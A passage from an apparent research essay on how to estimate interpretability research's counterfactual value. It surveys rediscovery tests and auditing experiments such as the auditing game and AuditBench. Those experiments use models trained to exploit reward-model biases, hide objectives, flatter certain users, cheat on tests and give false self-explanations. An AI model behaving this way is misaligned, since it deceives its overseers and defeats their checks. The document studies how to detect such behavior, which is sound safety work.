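One example from elsewhere in AI safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Critics argued that work on RLHF had sped up commercial AI by making products such as ChatGPT possible. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought its effect on the pace of AI was fairly small, partly because training models to imitate good human answers would have worked nearly as well.

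His argument depends on both the quality and the timing of the substitute. If imitation was available and almost as good, delaying human feedback would have changed little. Someone who thinks the method mattered more could agree that imitation was almost as good, but still argue that the small difference in quality made ChatGPT popular and that this popularity attracted investment. They would have to estimate when another company would have released an equally popular chatbot.

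Christiano knew much more than most people about the research and its alternatives, but he was judging the effects of his own work. The reasons he gives make his assessment useful. To use it as a measurement, we would also need answers to the same question from people who had no stake in the method, including some who had worked on the alternatives.

### A protocol for one finding

Potts's claim that induction heads led to better state space models is a good candidate for a structured survey because it links a finding to something people did with it. The organizers would first define the outcome as the release of a state space model whose designers had changed its architecture to make it better at copying from earlier text. They would then use papers and code to establish when this happened, and ask the designers what part induction heads had played.

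A survey could include 32 people in four groups of eight: designers of state space models, behavioral researchers, interpretability researchers who had not worked on induction heads, and forecasters with good records on other subjects. Eight people are too few for a precise average, but enough to reveal a large disagreement. The discoverers of induction heads would provide dates and correct factual errors, but wouldn't give probabilities.

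Everyone would receive the same file of material that was public the day before the finding appeared. It would include the results of copying tests, the known weaknesses of state space models and a list of groups trying to improve them. Each person would then answer these questions alone and in writing:

1. "Before the discovery of induction heads, were you, or was anyone you know of, working on something that could have led to this change? Please give dates and any documents."
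2. "Suppose nobody had ever examined the internals of a language model. How would designers most likely have arrived at this change? What would most likely have stopped them?"
3. "In that world, suppose interpretability's people and money had gone into behavioral research. What is the probability that designers would have made the change by the date they actually made it? Within one, two, five and ten years after that date? Ever?"
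4. "Please give the same six probabilities supposing that the people and money had instead gone into work unrelated to AI."
5. "Now suppose that interpretability existed, but that the discoverers of induction heads had dropped the idea before telling anyone. Please give the same six probabilities."
6. "If designers had made the change by another route, what fraction of the actual improvement in copying would they have achieved? Please give your best estimate, a low figure with a 10% chance that the truth is below it, and a high figure with a 10% chance that the truth is above it."

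Questions 3 to 5 give the probabilities of different delays in three comparison worlds, and question 6 gives the value of the substitute.

The organizers would point out any inconsistency in a person's answers and let the person revise them. Probabilities shouldn't fall as the period gets longer, and the answers to question 5 should be at least as high as those to question 4, because anyone who could have made the change without interpretability could still have made it if only one idea had disappeared. The same rule doesn't apply to question 3, since a larger behavioral field might have been faster.

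To test the effect of wording, the organizers could ask half of each group for the probability that designers would have made the change by each date, and the other half for the probability that they would not have. The two halves' average answers should add up to roughly 100%. If they add up to 130%, the wording had a large effect, and the organizers should publish both sets of answers.

The organizers should also test for hindsight bias. Some of the forecasters may never have heard of induction heads. The organizers could give them the file and ask which of ten plausible changes designers would make within two years if nobody studied the models' internals. The real change would be one of the ten, so the question wouldn't reveal the answer. If these forecasters gave the real change a 15% chance on average and those who knew about it gave 45%, hindsight would probably explain much of the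 gap.

Everyone would also answer about twenty questions with known answers, drawn from withheld software flaws and simulated histories. The organizers could score each answer by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An answer of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so people who average worse than that should get little weight. The organizers could use twenty questions to identify very poor forecasters, but not to rank the good ones reliably.

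Documents are the best check on the answers to question 1. If a designer says a similar change was already under way, dated code or a draft could confirm it. A confirmed project should count for more than several confident guesses, although the organizers would still need to estimate how likely it was to succeed.

Finally, the organizers should publish each group's results separately, because a combined average would hide any disagreement between the groups. Suppose the behavioral researchers' answers imply a delay of about one year and the interpretability researchers' answers imply a delay of about five. At a discount rate of 5%, the counterfactual share is 5% for a one-year delay and 22% for a five-year delay. The two groups could then read each other's reasons and answer again. If they disagree about whether a particular team was working on the problem, the organizers can ask that team.

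## Tests of whether AI systems can rediscover withheld findings

In a rediscovery test, researchers take an AI system that has never encountered a finding, give it only what people knew before the discovery, and see whether it reaches the same result. Experts who judge whether the finding would have been made anyway already know it, so hindsight can distort their answers in a way that it can't distort the system's. Researchers can also repeat the test many times, which nobody can do with history, and change how long the system works or which tools it has.

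The idea predates language models. The program BACON searched tables of numbers for simple patterns, such as two quantities whose ratio stays constant. It could rediscover the forms of well-known scientific laws, as King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, but people had already decided which quantities belonged in the table. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much harder test, in which a committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough and give an AI system all the knowledge available before it but nothing later.

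Even a perfect test would measure only part of the rediscovery rate. Suppose that other researchers take up a question at a rate of a per year, and that each attempt has a probability p of reaching the finding. If attempts are short and independent, the rediscovery rate is

h = a·p

A rediscovery test estimates p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, at least for the AI system in the test. It usually shows little about a, the yearly chance that someone makes an attempt, because the researchers running the test have decided that the system will make one. Suppose p is 75% and the discount rate is 5%. If a is 20%, then h, the yearly chance of rediscovery, is 15%, and the counterfactual share is 25%. If a is 1%, the share is 87%.

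### Guessing a paper's idea from its references

In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use a paper's reference list to work out what the paper proposed. They used 643 recent papers from a machine learning conference and from five Nature journals covering astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. For each paper, a model read the titles and abstracts of references published before that paper, then proposed five hypotheses. Other models judged whether each hypothesis matched the idea in the paper's title and abstract.

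When seven models each worked alone, between 3.4% and 15.0% of their hypotheses matched, depending on the model and the field. Chen and colleagues also built a multi-agent pipeline from the four best models. Each model proposed five hypotheses, they reviewed one another's proposals, and a tournament reduced the twenty candidates to five. On average, 36.0% of those five matched.

The pipeline's advantage is smaller if we count papers instead of hypotheses. It produced at least one match for 57.1% of the papers, compared with 55.1% for the best single model in each field. Its additional matches were mostly for papers where a single model could already find one. The pipeline would therefore help a laboratory a lot if it could test only one of the five hypotheses, but little if it could test all five.

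Machine learning, the field closest to interpretability, had the lowest match rates. In that field, the pipeline had a match rate of 22.9% and found at least one match for about 40% of the papers.

These figures probably overstate how close other researchers were to the same ideas. Authors choose many of their references after they know what they will report, so a paper's reference list contains clues to the discovery. If a list combines papers on protein folding with papers on a technique from optics, a reader can guess that someone applied the technique to proteins. Without the list, a researcher would have had to pick those papers out of many thousands. But working scientists also have unpublished results and conversations with colleagues, which the models lacked.

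The match rates also depend on the judges. Claude and GPT accepted matches more readily than Kimi and GLM, the other two models on the pipeline's judging panel, and Chen and colleagues have not yet checked the panel's judgments against human judgments. The pipeline's hypotheses were also about twice as long as the single models', which may have made a match easier to find.

### Findings about the internals of neural networks

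To make a discovery, someone has to propose an idea and then show that it is right. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) let AI agents run their own experiments in an environment called Station. Six agents choose research directions, send instructions to a coding assistant and publish papers for one another to read. A supervisor agent holds the others to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, each agent must assess its work from the viewpoint of an outside expert.

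Du and Chung withheld the findings of three recent conference papers. One paper was about whether a game-playing AI makes internal plans. Another was about patterns in a language model's output probabilities, which someone could in principle study without looking inside the model. The third was about how recurrent neural networks, which process information step by step, remember and forget their inputs.

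The agents received each paper's main research question and the materials for studying it, but had no internet access. Before the runs began, Du and Chung divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 sub-findings. A sub-finding counted as recovered only if the agents' final report stated something substantively similar and gave evidence for it. Averaged over three runs of 300 rounds for each paper, the agents recovered 62.7% of the sub-findings:

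| Withheld paper | All sub-findings | Strongest category | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing AI | 75.8% | Reading future moves from internal activity, 99.1% | Changing the plan by altering that activity, 60.5% |
| Patterns in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | Showing that the patterns exist, 100% | Using them to predict or generate text, 18.5% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | Gradual forgetting in linear networks, 60.5% | Abrupt forgetting in nonlinear networks, 7.4% |

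The planning result, which comes from a game about pushing boxes onto targets, is the most relevant to interpretability. To look for plans, a researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a concept such as a box's future path from the network's internal activity. The agents nearly always managed this. They had more trouble using what they found to change the network's behavior or to explain how it built its plans. For example, they failed to discover that it extends plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

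That finding counted as one of eleven sub-findings, with the same weight as the use of a probe that examines only a small part of the board. The 75.8% therefore does not measure how much of the paper's value the agents recovered. If we nevertheless set f, the fraction of the benefit that a substitute supplies, to 0.76, with h at 10% and a discount rate of 5%, the original paper's counterfactual share is 49%. If the missing explanations carried half the value, f would be 0.5 and the share would be 67%.

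Recovery also depends heavily on how researchers organize the agents. Two other AI research systems used some of the same underlying models and had at least as much experiment time as Station, but recovered only 14.4–20.6% of the sub-findings on average. Removing Station's supervisor and periodic self-assessment lowered its recovery on the planning paper from 75.8% to 57.9%. A single AI system's failure to recover a finding therefore doesn't show that the finding was hard to reach.

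The research question gave the agents a large advantage. Du and Chung asked whether the game-player forms internal plans and "how do these plans guide their behavior", and the second part implies that it does. The agents also received a trained game-player in which researchers had already found plans. Without the paper, a researcher would have had to suspect that such a system plans, then choose a suitable one to study. The agents recovered the least from the paper on recurrent networks, where they had to train their own models, though that paper may also have been harder for other reasons.

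The agents were much worse at choosing what to study. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought the proposals focused on minor details that would reveal little about planning. This was one person's opinion, and someone who had already decided which questions mattered might undervalue others. Still, the ratings suggest that agents choosing their own topics would have taken up the important questions less often than the recovery figures imply.

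The scoring looks fairly reliable for the planning paper. An AI judge did most of it, and the paper's author checked 66 of the judge's decisions without knowing which system had written each report, and agreed with 64. Du and Chung did not report a similar check for the other two papers.

In a separate experiment, Du and Chung gave the agents questions without a particular paper to match. One was about subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through unrelated data, such as strings of numbers. Researchers can train the second model by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The agents found that the trait passed on best when this set was neither very small nor very large. Todd Nief and colleagues reported the same pattern in a paper released after the agents' training data ended.

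The pattern looks like a true multiple discovery, but Du and Chung note that Lawrence Feng later made it disappear by tuning the learning rate for each size and using enough data. Two groups can reach the same result because they chose the same settings, so rediscovery is weak evidence that a finding is correct. Finding a misleading result early may have been worth little or nothing.

### Recognizing an answer and predicting that someone will find it

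*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier a task becomes when the test supplies part of the answer. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. For events after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 identified the method behind an advance 79.2% of the time when given four options. When it had to propose a method itself, it scored 5.04 out of 10 overall and 3.3 for how closely the proposal resembled what scientists had done.

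The models were no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. A model can therefore be good at recognizing how a problem might be solved but bad at predicting whether anyone will solve it soon, and estimating h requires both abilities.

All six models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. The benchmark's design may explain part of this, because every advance in its timing questions had happened by March 2026, which leaves out advances that took longer than expected. A forecaster who correctly believed that certain advances were equally likely to arrive in 2025 or 2030 would look too pessimistic, because the benchmark would include only those that arrived in 2025. Even so, a model's estimate of how long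 a rediscovery would have taken is likely to be too long, which would exaggerate the original finding's value.

Wu and colleagues gave human participants and GPT-4o, an older model, the same evidence on 100 advances in AI. The participants correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The researchers told participants to skip any advance they recognized, but some may have remembered more than they realized. The comparison gives modest support for asking experts about rival discoveries, though it doesn't show how people compare with newer models.

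### Keeping the answer out of the training data

Disconnecting an AI system from the internet doesn't remove what it learned in training. The planning paper appeared in April 2025, and the training data of the models in Station ended on dates between January 2025 and January 2026, so some of the models might have seen it. Du and Chung reply that direct questions and the other research systems failed to yield most of the findings, and that the agents had to produce evidence. This makes simple recitation unlikely. But a faint memory that such game-players make plans could still have steered the agents toward the right experiments.

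Other tests suggest that remembering published findings helps. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) turned neuroscience papers into interactive exercises and found that agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended. In Chen and colleagues' test, the pipeline's match rate was 31.1% for the 236 papers published after every model's training cutoff, about 8.5 percentage points lower than for earlier papers. The two sets of papers covered different mixes of fields, so memory may not explain the whole difference. The 31.1% is the safer figure for estimating what the models could work out for themselves.

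Researchers can also disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restated landmark results as puzzles without the field's technical terms, to make them harder for a model to recognize. But whoever writes the puzzle knows the solution, and may leave out the false leads that confused the original researchers.

Unpublished results provide a stronger control because an AI system can't have memorized a paper that wasn't public. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, gave an AI research system data from an unpublished experiment in which cooling had protected mouse brains from injury. They asked it to find the chemical changes that might explain the protection. The system identified the same main pathway as the human team, and nine of its top fifteen chemicals were also among the team's. However, the human team had already had the idea, run the experiment and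 decided what to measure, so the test covered only the analysis.

A more ambitious approach is to train a model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a language model whose training text is meant to end in 1930. They want to see whether such models can reach later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 work on computation. They have not yet shown that one can. Talkie can write some one-line computer programs after seeing examples, but it is far weaker than the systems in Station.

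It is also hard to keep later information out of old text. A modern introduction to an old book can mention later events, and Talkie's training data included information about the New Deal, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Training it for conversation added more modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used recent Claude models to judge its answers and to write practice conversations with it.

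Researchers can check for leaks by measuring how low a probability a model gives to descriptions of later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) combines this measure with direct questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, found that models whose training text didn't end in 1840 also gave lower probabilities to descriptions of later events. Lower probabilities are therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked. Direct questions can reveal particular leaks, although a model may have learned a fact without being able to state it.

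For interpretability, the useful training cutoff would be much later. A model trained only on text from before the discovery of induction heads could know a great deal about neural networks without knowing about that finding. But researchers would still have to teach it to run experiments, and if they used current models to teach it, they could reintroduce the knowledge they had withheld.

### When the rediscovery rate rises

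These tests measure AI systems at one point in time. As the systems improve, more of them can take up a question and each attempt is more likely to succeed, so both a and p rise. Mathematics is the clearest example. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. By its count, people and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before early December 2026, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

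If the rate was constant during those six months, it was

h = −ln(1 − 0.32)/0.5 ≈ 77% a year

If there were fewer than 32 solutions over the previous 34 years, the rate was about 1% a year or less, so it rose roughly seventyfold. The two independent refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 also suggest that AI systems at different companies can now reach the same result soon after one another.

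We shouldn't assume a rate of 77% for interpretability, because mathematicians had stated these problems in advance and a computer can check a proof. An interpretability finding may answer a question that nobody had asked, and it can take human judgment to tell whether an explanation is good. Du and Chung's agents also tended to drift toward questions with a clear measure of progress, such as how much a network could remember, and away from explaining how it remembered. The rise may therefore come later in interpretability, or be smaller.

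Even a later rise can greatly reduce the value of a finding made today. The average acceleration is the area under the curve that shows the chance that nobody else has made the discovery yet. Take a finding with a rediscovery rate of 2.5% a year, and suppose that after five years, AI research raises the rate to 50%. The average wait becomes

(1 − e^(−0.025·5))/0.025 + e^(−0.025·5)/0.5 ≈ 4.7 + 1.8 = 6.5 years

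The first term is the average wait during the first five years, and the second is the average wait after that. With a discount rate of 5% and a constant yearly benefit, the results are:

| Rediscovery rate | Average acceleration | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year forever | 40 years | 67% |
| 2.5% for five years, then 50% | 6.5 years | 27% |
| 2.5% for one year, then 50% | 2.9 years | 13% |

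The expected date of the rise can matter more than the rate of rediscovery among human researchers. If the rate before the rise were 10% instead of 2.5%, the average wait in the five-year case would fall only from 6.5 years to 5.1. Without the rise, the same change would reduce the wait from 40 years to 10. An estimator who expects AI to take over much of this research should therefore spend less effort measuring past rates of rediscovery and more forecasting when AI will be able to do the work.

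Findings that people need soon are much less affected. If people need the finding in the example for a single decision two years from now, its counterfactual share is 95% whether or not the rate rises in year five. This favors work that bears on models companies are about to release over work whose benefits would come mainly in the 2030s.

### A version with behavioral tools only

Nobody appears to have run a rediscovery test of how often AI agents would reach interpretability's practical conclusions using only behavioral methods. Researchers could adapt Station to run one.

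The organizers would choose about twenty interpretability findings published after the agents' training data ended. They would run two versions of each test with the same agents, question and computing budget. In the full-access version, agents could examine and alter the model's internals. In the behavioral version, they could only send inputs and read outputs, and the model would have to run on a separate machine because agents that can run code could otherwise open the file containing its parameters. The organizers would also need to decide in advance whether output probabilities count as behavior, since many companies don't reveal them.

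The list of sub-findings would have to change, because one of Station's items for the planning paper requires agents to find plans in a particular part of the network, which is impossible with behavioral tools. A fairer list would contain conclusions that either approach could support, such as whether the game-player looks several moves ahead and whether it changes course when a route becomes blocked. Agents could also predict its moves in new puzzles, and the organizers could score those predictions without a judge. The organizers should report findings that are purely about internals separately, and ask what people could do with them that they couldn't do with the behavioral conclusions.

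Half of the runs would begin with the original research question, and the other half with a broad request, such as to explain how the game-player chooses its moves. If behavioral agents often found evidence of planning when asked about it but almost never looked for it otherwise, p would be high while a might be low. Interpretability's contribution would have been to raise the question, and a test that supplied the question in every run would not measure that contribution.

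The organizers should record when each conclusion first appears with adequate evidence, and treat runs that never reach it as censored. Running the agents for longer may not help much. Station recovered 61.2% of sub-findings after 100 rounds and 62.7% after 300.

Suppose that agents with full access reach 70% of the practical conclusions, and agents with behavioral tools reach 49%. If the conclusions are equally valuable, dividing 49% by 70% gives a rough f of 0.7, which allows for the agents' general weaknesses. With h at 10% and a discount rate of 5%, the average finding's counterfactual share would be 53%, compared with 33% if behavioral research were a complete substitute.

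The behavioral agents might fail to recover the interpretability findings because they are poor behavioral researchers. To check for this, the organizers should include some conclusions that people have already reached by behavioral methods, again from papers too recent for the agents to have seen. If the agents can't recover those either, their failures on the interpretability findings are very weak evidence that behavioral methods couldn't have produced them.

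Success could be misleading too, because current AI systems were trained on much of the interpretability literature. An agent might test for planning because earlier papers reported plans inside similar networks, and those papers wouldn't exist in a world without the field. Avoiding this would require a model trained on text that leaves out interpretability, much as Talkie's training text was meant to leave out everything after 1930. With ordinary models, the test would show what behavioral research could do with the help of earlier interpretability findings, so it would be better for estimating the effect of removing one paper than of removing the whole field.

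## Experiments comparing interpretability with behavioral methods

A rediscovery test using only behavioral tools is still a proposal, but researchers have run similar, simpler experiments. They give matched investigators the same AI model and the same question, let only some of them use interpretability tools, and count how often each group gets the right answer. This is the most direct test of whether behavioral work would have reached the same conclusion, because researchers can observe what investigators find without the tools, rather than wait for a rival to appear by chance or ask experts to imagine one.

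These experiments measure uplift, the improvement in investigators' results when they have a tool compared with when they don't. Suppose investigators with behavioral tools find the cause of a strange behavior in 45% of attempts, and adding an interpretability tool raises this to 60%. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If a company needs the answer by the end of the investigation, a quarter of the successes (15 out of 60) depended on the tool. That fraction estimates the tool's counterfactual share, but only for investigations already decided on.

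The estimate also depends on which tools the comparison group has. An interpretability tool may seem very valuable if that group can only chat with the model, but worthless if it has good behavioral tools.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces more words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity, which is also hard to decode.

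A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of features, each of which tends to appear with a recognizable concept, such as AI regulation. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and a second model to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilds, but the descriptions often contain false details. Steering changes a model's activations while it is writing, for example to push it toward honest answers.

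### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden problem and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model tried to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired this aim. It first learned from made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

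*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it did not find the objective.

This is weak evidence for interpretability. Only one team worked without access to the model's internals, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. It also lacked the training data, which a behavioral researcher at the same company could have searched. Once people know the answer, they can't replay the game with different tools.

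AI agents can replay the game, so researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same state and compare their average success with and without a tool. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced an automated investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and training-data search were both "key to winning". The company had also used this game to develop the agent, so success rates may be lower on unfamiliar problems.

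Credit is hard to divide between those two tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the fictional Oxford documents. The successful autoencoder may have worked partly as an elaborate way of searching the training data. If so, someone with the data and an ordinary search tool might have done just as well.

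### A success for natural-language autoencoders

To separate the two, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents, then had new agents investigate the same model with different combinations of tools. Agents with the natural-language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen agents do with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the tool to the response, and found descriptions of the behavior as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help.

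This is the clearest matched comparison in interpretability's favor, but the benefit depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the early training text, which contained the Oxford documents, search worked well by itself and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder did help when they could search all the training data. In that case, the agents seemed to expect the problem to come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there and missed the documents. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect biases they had already noticed to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

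The researchers had some advantages that an investigator of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. They applied the tool at a stage of the model's computation where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later stage, the tool's output mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The grading rules may also have favored the tool. To win, an agent had to show that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. The researchers had changed the rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they believed the old rules had unfairly ignored. But an agent with only behavioral tools could have found every bias and still lost, because it had no evidence of what the model knew.

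If the uplift is real, it should be credited to this type of tool rather than to one team's paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that another researcher, Chalnev, had independently developed a closely related method.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

A single model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors. For example, some models subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each behavior appears in four models, two that learned it from sample conversations and two that learned it from made-up documents describing it. The models in each pair were then trained not to confess the behavior, with tougher training for one than the other.

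The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. After each investigation it submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs per model in each. In one configuration the agent could only chat with the model it was investigating, and in each of the other twelve it also had one other tool.

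In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported success rates of about 37% with chat alone and over 50% with the best black-box tools. The revised figures are 35.5% with chat alone and 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% with the three best tools, all behavioral. One tool supplies the first words of the model's reply, another has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the most successful has it continue plain text outside any conversation. For each tool, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts and collects the responses. Without this automation, the three techniques did no better than chat.

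Interpretability tools helped only on the easier models. On models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering toward honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, well below the rate with chat alone.

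The averages hide a dramatic success. One behavior was skepticism about proposals to regulate AI. In the announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that activation oracles raised the success rate on this behavior from 0% to 88%. The revised results for models that learned it from documents and had the milder training are:

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
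| Chat only | 1 |
| Chat and a sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Chat and activation oracles | 14 |
| Chat and automated first words | 15 |
| Chat and automated text continuation | 15 |

Activation oracles have an uplift of 81 percentage points over chat alone but none over the two behavioral tools. Reporting only the first comparison would make interpretability look almost indispensable. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so all the tools might do worse on a new problem.

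None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behavior. The model wrote messages from people who said they were Anthropic employees, which prompted the agent to check how the model treated such people.

However, no agent had both an interpretability tool and one of the best behavioral tools. AuditBench therefore shows that those behavioral tools were better on average, but not how much interpretability would add for an investigator who already had them. That depends on how often the two kinds of tool succeed on the same models, which also affects how credit should be divided between them.

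The tools also differed in how easily the agent could direct them. The activation oracles and the sparse autoencoder gave it results from 50 fixed prompts, while the automated behavioral tools let it suggest a topic and get new prompts about it. Some of the behavioral tools' advantage may therefore come from this extra control.

### Why useful evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the hidden behavior before any agent used it. Tools that did well on this check often didn't make the agents more successful, a difference the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

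Agents often underused helpful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue plain text, they never tried it. They also spent time investigating false confessions of misbehavior, which models steered toward honesty often produced.

Even when the evidence was relevant, agents sometimes failed to work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They made similar mistakes with behavioral evidence. Summaries of test conversations described a model that became more and more enthusiastic, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

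A tool may therefore show no uplift because it provides no useful information or because the investigator cannot use it. A human expert or a more capable agent might have recognized what the programming features meant. A counterfactual estimate should be based on what the tool adds for whoever would actually do the work. If companies use their best models to investigate new ones, results from Haiku 4.5 could underestimate the value of both interpretability and behavioral tools.

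### Models that explain themselves truthfully or falsely

Experiments can also make interpretability look more useful than it is. If investigators in the comparison group ask poor questions, an interpretability tool may get credit for revealing something that better questions would have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder.

One experiment used 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned no explanations, and some learned to give confident but false ones. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and then predicted others, with or without the output of one additional tool.

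Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on the possible uplift. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the output of an interpretability tool, X a new case, and Y the model's decision in that case. Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much we learn about Y from W once we know everything else. If the tool adds nothing to what we already learned from the model's behavior, I is zero and so is the uplift. If it adds 0.02 nats, a standard unit of information, the uplift can't exceed 10 percentage points. The formula implies that extra information never hurts an ideal investigator, who can always ignore it, but real agents can do worse with a tool, as they did in AuditBench.

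The best interpretability tool was relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each part of the input affects the model's decision. These are the average percentages of decisions that each method predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two percentage points:

| Method, using the same ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
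| Agent with nothing else | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Agent with the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Agent with relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple program that tries possible rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, using their explanations worked at least as well as examining their internals. When they gave false explanations or hadn't learned to explain themselves, relevance patching improved predictions by about four or five percentage points, and by about ten when the agent could see only three decisions. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit. Interpretability was therefore most useful when behavioral evidence was scarce or misleading, as its proponents would expect.

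But the last row of the table makes the result less impressive. The program saw only the ten decisions and predicted new ones by a vote among all the rules that fitted them. When the explanations were false, it did almost as well as the agent with relevance patching. The program did know the general form of the rules, which an investigator of a real model wouldn't. Even so, the AI agent could have learned more from the ten decisions than it did, so part of relevance patching's uplift may have made up for weak behavioral analysis.

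### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

Researchers had deliberately trained behaviors into all of these models. Karvonen and colleagues' prompt-editing experiment, published in August 2026, instead used behaviors that arose in ordinary models. Their automated system, CHIVE, finds an odd behavior in a model's responses, then edits the prompt to test which changes affect it. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

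Agents then estimated the probability that a particular edit would change a behavior. Karvonen and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the chance that an agent gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, agents that only read the transcript scored 0.814. Agents with sparse autoencoders scored 0.812, those with activation oracles 0.810, and those with natural-language autoencoders 0.808.

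The result was similar for a second target model and for agents from other companies, although Google's Gemini did much worse with some tools. Its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. More tool use and an overnight automated search for better instructions also produced no uplift.

The agents did pay attention to the tools, which sometimes corrected and sometimes misled them. In one case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", a name it had copied from an unrelated setting in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent using them wrongly concluded that changing the setting would not affect Gemma's choice. The agent that read only the transcript noticed where the name came from.

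More generally, the tools described what was already visible in the transcript. Their descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the connection for only three.

### Would the result hold for harder cases?

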